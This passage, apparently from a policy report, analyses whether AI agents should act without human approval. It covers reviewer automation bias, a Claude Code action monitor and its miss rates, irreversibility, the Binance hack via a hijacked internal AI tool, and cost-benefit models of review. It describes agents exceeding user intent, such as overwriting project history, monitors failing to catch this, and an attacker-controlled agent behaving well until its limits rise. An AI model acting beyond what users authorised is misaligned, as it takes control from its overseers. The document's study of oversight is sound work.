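A better explanation from the agent may make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that browses the web to answer questions. They designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers warn that summaries of an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

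Evidence from outside the agent seems more useful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating of each answer, based on the judgments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

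The trial cannshow how much of the gain came from the rating and how much from the benchmark figure. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, in which case a green light would make a wrong answer more convincing. For the pump invoice, the warehouse's record of 90 pumps would be better evidence than a second model's check of the agent's calculation.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

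Airport security tests its screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them. A company could do the same by occasionally giving the clerk who approves payments an invoice with a wrong account number or a missing delivery. The payment software must block these planted requests even if the clerk approves them. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how many real errors the clerk catches.

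The test takes time to produce a reliable result. A clerk who reviews 200 payments a day, with errors planted in one of every 100, will see 50 planted errors in 25 working days. If she catches 40, her score is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank two good reviewers. Singapore's suggested audits of override rates and response times are cheaper, and a firm could use them to decide whom to test more often.

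Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. Their success rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they saw how their first solutions had done. The samples are small, and some of the improvement was probably due to practice, but the results suggest that reviewers should learn promptly about each planted error they miss, and that the effect of a single reminder wears off quickly.

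### Software that reviews agents

Automated monitoring avoids fatigue, but it also misses errors. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't influence its decision. Human reviewers rarely have this protection because they usually read the agent's summary.

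In Anthropic's test, the system missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

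How many harmful actions software and human reviewers stop together depends heavily on how a firm combines them. Suppose the software misses 17 percent of harmful actions and a person misses 40 percent. If both check every action, either can block it and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 7 percent of harmful actions get through. If the person sees only what the software flags and can overrule it, about 50 percent get through, because the person never sees the 17 percent that the software missed and wrongly approves 40 percent of the rest. The second arrangement costs the firm much less and tires reviewers less. A firm could make it safer by letting the software block the most dangerous actions without giving the reviewer a way to approve them.

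## The case for and against forbidding automatic execution

Many execution bans let an agent prepare an action for a person to approve, while stricter ones, such as California's rule on insurance denials, let the agent only recommend. The main alternative is to let the agent act alone within hard limits, as stock-trading programs do. Some errors get through under any of these rules, so the choice depends on how much harm each one prevents, what it costs and who bears the loss when it fails.

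### Who answers for the act

If a person decides to make a payment or refuse a loan, a court can ask them why and a regulator can punish them. An agent has no license to lose and no money to pay damages. Responsibility is even harder to trace when several agents work together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equally creditworthy loan applicants. One group has shorter credit histories, so each agent is less certain about those applicants and lowers their scores for that reason. Every agent treats applicants with the same score alike and passes its own fairness check, but the bank still lends less to the group with shorter histories, perhaps without any manager having chosen that result.

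Opponents of bans can reply that the law can hold a firm responsible without requiring anyone to approve each action, as Singapore's already does. A human approver might not have helped the loan applicants either, because the bias shows up only in overall approval rates and an approver sees one file at a time. The argument from responsibility is therefore strongest where the duty is personal, as a doctor's is. Europe's arguments about dignity and the right to contest a decision apply more widely and do not depend on who pays damages.

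### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a named approver can also put the blame on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold someone responsible who had limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

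Suppose a bank gives a clerk 30 seconds to check each transfer that an agent proposes. If the clerk approves a transfer to a thief, the approval record includes the clerk's name but not the names of the manager who set the time limit or the company that sold the agent.

Experiments suggest that people assign blame this way, at least in some situations. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system shared moral responsibility as teammates, people shifted it toward the human, even when that meant blaming themselves. Research on cars is more mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

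Supporters of approval can answer that the bank should give the clerk more time and better information rather than remove the clerk. Reviewers in experiments catch some errors, though they miss many. The law could also make the bank bear the loss from an approved error unless the clerk acted dishonestly. The bank would then have a reason to pay for careful review, a reason it lacks if it can blame the clerk.

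### Harm that nobody can undo

If nobody can reverse an action, discovering the error afterward does not help the victim, so any check has to come first. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly:

- someone has a full record of how things were before;
- the agent's user can restore that state without needing another person's help; and
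- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A transfer to a thief fails the second condition because the thief has to cooperate. A leaked medical record fails the third, even if the hospital deletes every copy it can find.

This argument supports bans on particular actions rather than on agents in general. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from easiest to hardest to undo. They put 333 in the easiest class, which includes tools that only read data, and 115 in the hardest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. Some of those 115 can do little damage. For example, nobody can unsend a message that says "running ten minutes late", but few people would want to have to approve it first.

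People could also dispute where the boundary of such a ban lies. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with the draft on 75 and chose a higher class for 67. An action that appears to undo another can even cause new harm. In one database test, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the original state but also erased a row that someone else had since added to the table.

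A narrower rule does not necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted how often different rules would have required approval. Their software, which became stricter about sending data out once the agent had read some, would have required it 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In a separate set of attacks, however, the software would have stopped all 29 of the harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18.

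### One fault, thousands of actions

A faulty agent can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it, as Knight Capital's trading program did. It could get the account number wrong on every payment, where a tired clerk might mistype it once. If 200 banks rent the same model, a bad update could reach all of them on the same morning. Agents can also cause trouble without malfunctioning. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal in an unexpected way can create weaknesses in a bank's systems that are hard to spot and get worse as the agent keeps running.

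*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) argues that AI systems tend to fail together in novel or ambiguous situations, and that human staff protect against this because they do not share those failures. It adds that a firm that automates a job loses the experience its staff would need to recover from a failure.

A hard limit can often stop a repeated fault faster and more cheaply than a reviewer can. But each firm's limit covers only that firm. If 200 banks each cap their agent's losses at $10 million, they could still lose $2 billion in total. Human approval would slow the fault at every firm, provided the reviewers do not all rely on summaries written by the faulty model.

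### The Binance theft

Giving an agent the power to act also makes it worth hijacking. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that included taking over one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool, according to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. He downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware,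 according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to reach the systems of two more engineers. There they found a credential that let them run new software on Binance's servers, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later, they used the credential to run a script that reached Binance's transaction-signing service.

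Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he explains that the other steps were familiar and that "none of it required a model", including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

The theft supports the argument about hijacking, but it is weaker evidence for banning payments by AI agents. The AI tool reportedly helped the attackers reach more computers. A ban on agents' payments would not have affected that, but stricter limits on the tool's access might have.

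Ordinary software made the payments without anyone approving them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some funds in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet and pay out without human approval because customers want their money quickly. The largest of the emptied wallets had sent 18.9 million transactions. Requiring a person to approve every withdrawal might have stopped the thieves, but it would have made fast withdrawals impractical.

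Requiring approval only for rare and powerful instructions would have been much less disruptive. The thieves got Binance's system to sign an instruction that gave their program control of the main wallet. A single transaction then moved about $2.53 billion. If Binance had required two people to approve any instruction that transferred control of a wallet, ordinary withdrawals could have continued as before. The approvers would have needed separate, secure devices, since the attackers had already compromised several engineers' computers.

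The theft also shows the limits of a human on the loop. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the thieves' program worked outside the normal withdrawal system, and the last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first. Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. Its findings are preliminary, and outside experts are to review them.

### A rule that inspectors can check

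A plain ban is easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk. If the law requires a person to approve every transfer above $100,000, an inspector who finds one that nobody approved has found a violation. Under guidance like the OCC's, the inspector would have to argue that the bank's controls were too weak for its circumstances. A firm subject to a plain rule also knows in advance what it may build.

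However, a click on "approve" does not prove that anyone considered the payment. Cigna's denials of insurance claims, for example, were signed in batches. If the rule requires "meaningful" review, it is no longer clear-cut. Like bans, hard limits are easy to check, because a log shows whether a payment exceeded the limit.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes tiers instead, with triggers for escalation much like those the FSB recommends. A severe anomaly would also suspend the agent's authority. This approach gives firms more chances to classify an action as routine when it isn't, so inspectors would have to check the classification as well as the approvals.

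### When waiting does harm

Delay can hurt people too. A patient who waits a week for a prescription may miss doses, and a family may lose an apartment while a bank reviews a deposit payment. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats reviewers' time as scarce. In its model, an AI draft is worth checking only if its risk of error is high enough to justify making other work wait.

A small increase in review time can cause long waits when reviewers are already busy. If payments arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula gives the average time from a payment's arrival to a decision, in hours:

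*W = 1 / (m − a)*

where *m* is the number of payments that a reviewer can check in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive. With 60 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 66, the average is 10 minutes. If each review takes about 3.5 seconds longer, capacity falls to 62 and the average rises to 30 minutes.

A firm can shorten the wait for human review by hiring more reviewers, but if this made the service too expensive, some people would lose it altogether. Lawmakers can also limit the harm from these rules by forbidding automatic execution of only one outcome, as California does for insurers.

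Some threats also develop too fast for people to decide how to respond, such as the electrical faults that protective relays interrupt. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports the exchange's claim that it protected customers from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026. That is about three per second, far too many for staff to decide individually.

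Supporters of bans on automatic execution can exempt defensive actions and still require human approval for other actions. A rule could let agents hold a payment on their own, since an employee can usually release it later, but require a person to approve sending one. But the exemption should not cover every action that someone calls defensive, since wrongly shutting down a hospital's network could endanger patients.

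### An illustrative calculation

These invented figures show how the stakes change the case for forbidding automatic execution. Suppose an agent makes an error in one of every 1,000 payments, and a human review costs $4 and catches half of the errors. Some of the firm's payments are for $5,000, and it can recover 80 percent of that amount after an error. Others are irreversible transfers of $500,000.

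| | $5,000 payment | $500,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one error | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Average loss per payment without review | $1 | $500 |
| Average loss that review prevents | $0.50 | $250 |
| Cost of review | $4 | $4 |
| Total average cost with review | $4.50 | $254 |

The firm should let the agent act alone on the smaller payments, because it would otherwise spend $4 to save 50 cents. For the large transfers, the same $4 would save $250.

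The probability *p* that a review prevents a loss is 0.0005 here, so under the formula *p × L > c*, review pays for itself when an error costs more than $8,000. If 80 percent of a mistaken payment can be recovered, a loss of $8,000 corresponds to a payment of $40,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition and concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best, because the cost of errors, the cost of review and the skill of reviewers all vary.

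### Repeated faults, weak reviewers and unknown error rates

The calculation treats errors as scattered, but they may come all at once. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 of the $5,000 payments a day without error, except on one day in 1,000, when a fault sends every payment to the wrong account. The average error rate is still one in 1,000 and the average loss $1 per payment, but the firm loses $10 million on the day of the fault. It may lose even more, because having to pursue thousands of recipients at once could leave it recovering less than 80 percent.

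Reviewing every payment would cost $40 million over those 1,000 days, four times the loss. A limit on the total paid per day would not help, since the fault changes the recipients but not the total. But the firm could have a person review one payment in 100 before it goes out, for $400 a day. If the reviewer catches half of the errors she sees and stops the agent at the first one, about 200 wrong payments will get through on average, at a cost of $200,000. Over the 1,000 days, the firm would spend $400,000 on review to save about $9.8 million. The review fails if the fault also makes the wrong payments look normal to the reviewer.

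Weak reviewers matter most for the large transfers. A reviewer who catches 1 percent of the errors saves $5 per transfer, more than the $4 she costs. The review therefore passes a cost-benefit test but leaves $495 of the original $500 loss. *READY or Not* (2026) tested business agents under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds. That assumption, rather than the agents' ability, determined how much of the range of reliability they could reach.

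Reviewers can also block correct payments. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that handing a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those cases. That is hard to achieve when the agent is right 99.9 percent of the time. In the example, a reviewer who wrongly blocked 1 percent of the large transfers would cancel out the benefit of review if each such mistake cost the firm about $24,600.

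In practice, a firm introducing an agent does not know the agent's error rate. Reviewing the $5,000 payments would pay for itself only if the agent were wrong more than once in 125 payments. By the *3 / n* rule, 375 independent payments without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is lower. For the irreversible transfers, review pays for itself even if the agent is wrong only once in 62,500 payments. The firm would need 187,500 transfers without an error before it could justify removing the reviewer on cost grounds.

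### When a stricter ban is better

Approval leaves an average loss of $250 on each $500,000 transfer. Under a stricter ban, an employee would work out the payment from the original documents and send it herself. If this costs $60 per transfer and she makes an error once in 10,000 transfers, the average total cost is $110, compared with $254 for approval and $500 for an unattended agent.

The result depends on how often the employee makes mistakes. If she makes more than about one error in 2,600 transfers, approval is cheaper. If she is wrong as often as the agent, the total is $560 and the ban is the worst of the three options. A firm could reduce its losses further by having the agent calculate the amount separately and comparing the two answers before the employee sends the money.

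A hard limit cannot contain the loss when a single action causes all of it. A size limit, for example, either allows a $500,000 transfer in full or blocks it. Other fixed rules, such as a list of approved accounts, may help, but they cannot be used to tell that the firm owes the recipient nothing.

A stricter ban is therefore most useful when one action can do severe and irreversible harm, software cannot check the fact the decision depends on, and people who make the decision themselves do much better than people who approve a proposal. It is also easier to justify when the actions are rare, because the firm gains little from automating them.

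### Who should have to prove what

When nobody knows how safe an agent is, the law needs a default. It can allow automatic execution until someone proves harm, in which case the evidence comes from the first people harmed, or it can forbid automatic execution until someone proves safety. A ban makes people who would have benefited wait, perhaps indefinitely, because it can prevent the use that would produce the proof.

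Some tests can provide evidence without breaking the ban, such as running the agent alongside the clerks who make the payments. A staged release like Utah's can add real cases under supervision. Neither method fully shows what happens when the agent acts alone, since customers and thieves may behave differently once no person is checking. A regulator could allow a small trial with capped losses and guaranteed compensation for anyone harmed.

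The firm or developer is usually better placed than a customer to provide the evidence, because it has the logs. The amount of proof required should depend on the stakes. An agent should not need 187,500 error-free cases before it may pay for office supplies, but 375 would be far too few for one that makes half-million-dollar transfers. At 100 such transfers a day, collecting 187,500 cases would take more than five years. Firms could pool their results if they used the same version of the same agent and recorded errors consistently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2025 report to India's central bank as the first Indian proposal to record what an AI system did as well as what it decided.

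The procedure from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues requires anyone who wants to automate a job to justify doing so. Automation must first offer a net benefit of at least 15 percent, then pass four checks, on lost expertise, resilience, regulation and public trust. If it fails, a person keeps either the job or some control over it. The procedure makes a firm consider risks that are easy to overlook, but its thresholds are based on the judgment of staff at Santander's AI lab rather than data on past failures.

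### Rules that expire or loosen

An expiry date forces someone to look at the evidence again. The regulator has to justify renewing a ban, and the firm has to show that its agent should still have a permission. For dangerous actions, it is safer to put the expiry date on the permission, because the agent then loses its authority if officials are too busy to decide.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set review dates by projecting how risks will change. In one example, a job scores 0.62 for regulatory risk, below the limit of 0.70. They assume this risk rises by 0.05 a year, so it would reach 0.77 after three years. The firm may automate the job now but must re-evaluate it within that time. The same method can set a review date for a job left to people because the AI is not yet reliable enough. The dates are only as reliable as the assumed trends, so a firm should also reconsider after a serious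 error.

An agent's authority can also change with its record. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose giving agents more autonomy while they comply with the rules and less after a violation. But a good record on small payments is weak evidence about large ones, and an attacker who controlled an agent could make it behave well until its limit rose. The firm should therefore raise the limit in steps and require new evidence for each one.

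A law could combine these ideas for transfers above $100,000. It might require human approval until a firm had met a stated error rate in an independent test, then allow the agent to act alone for two years. The permission would end early if the supplier replaced the model or if losses passed a set amount. A bank that had dismissed its payment clerks could not easily return to human approval then, so the law would also have to require banks to keep enough trained staff to do the work.
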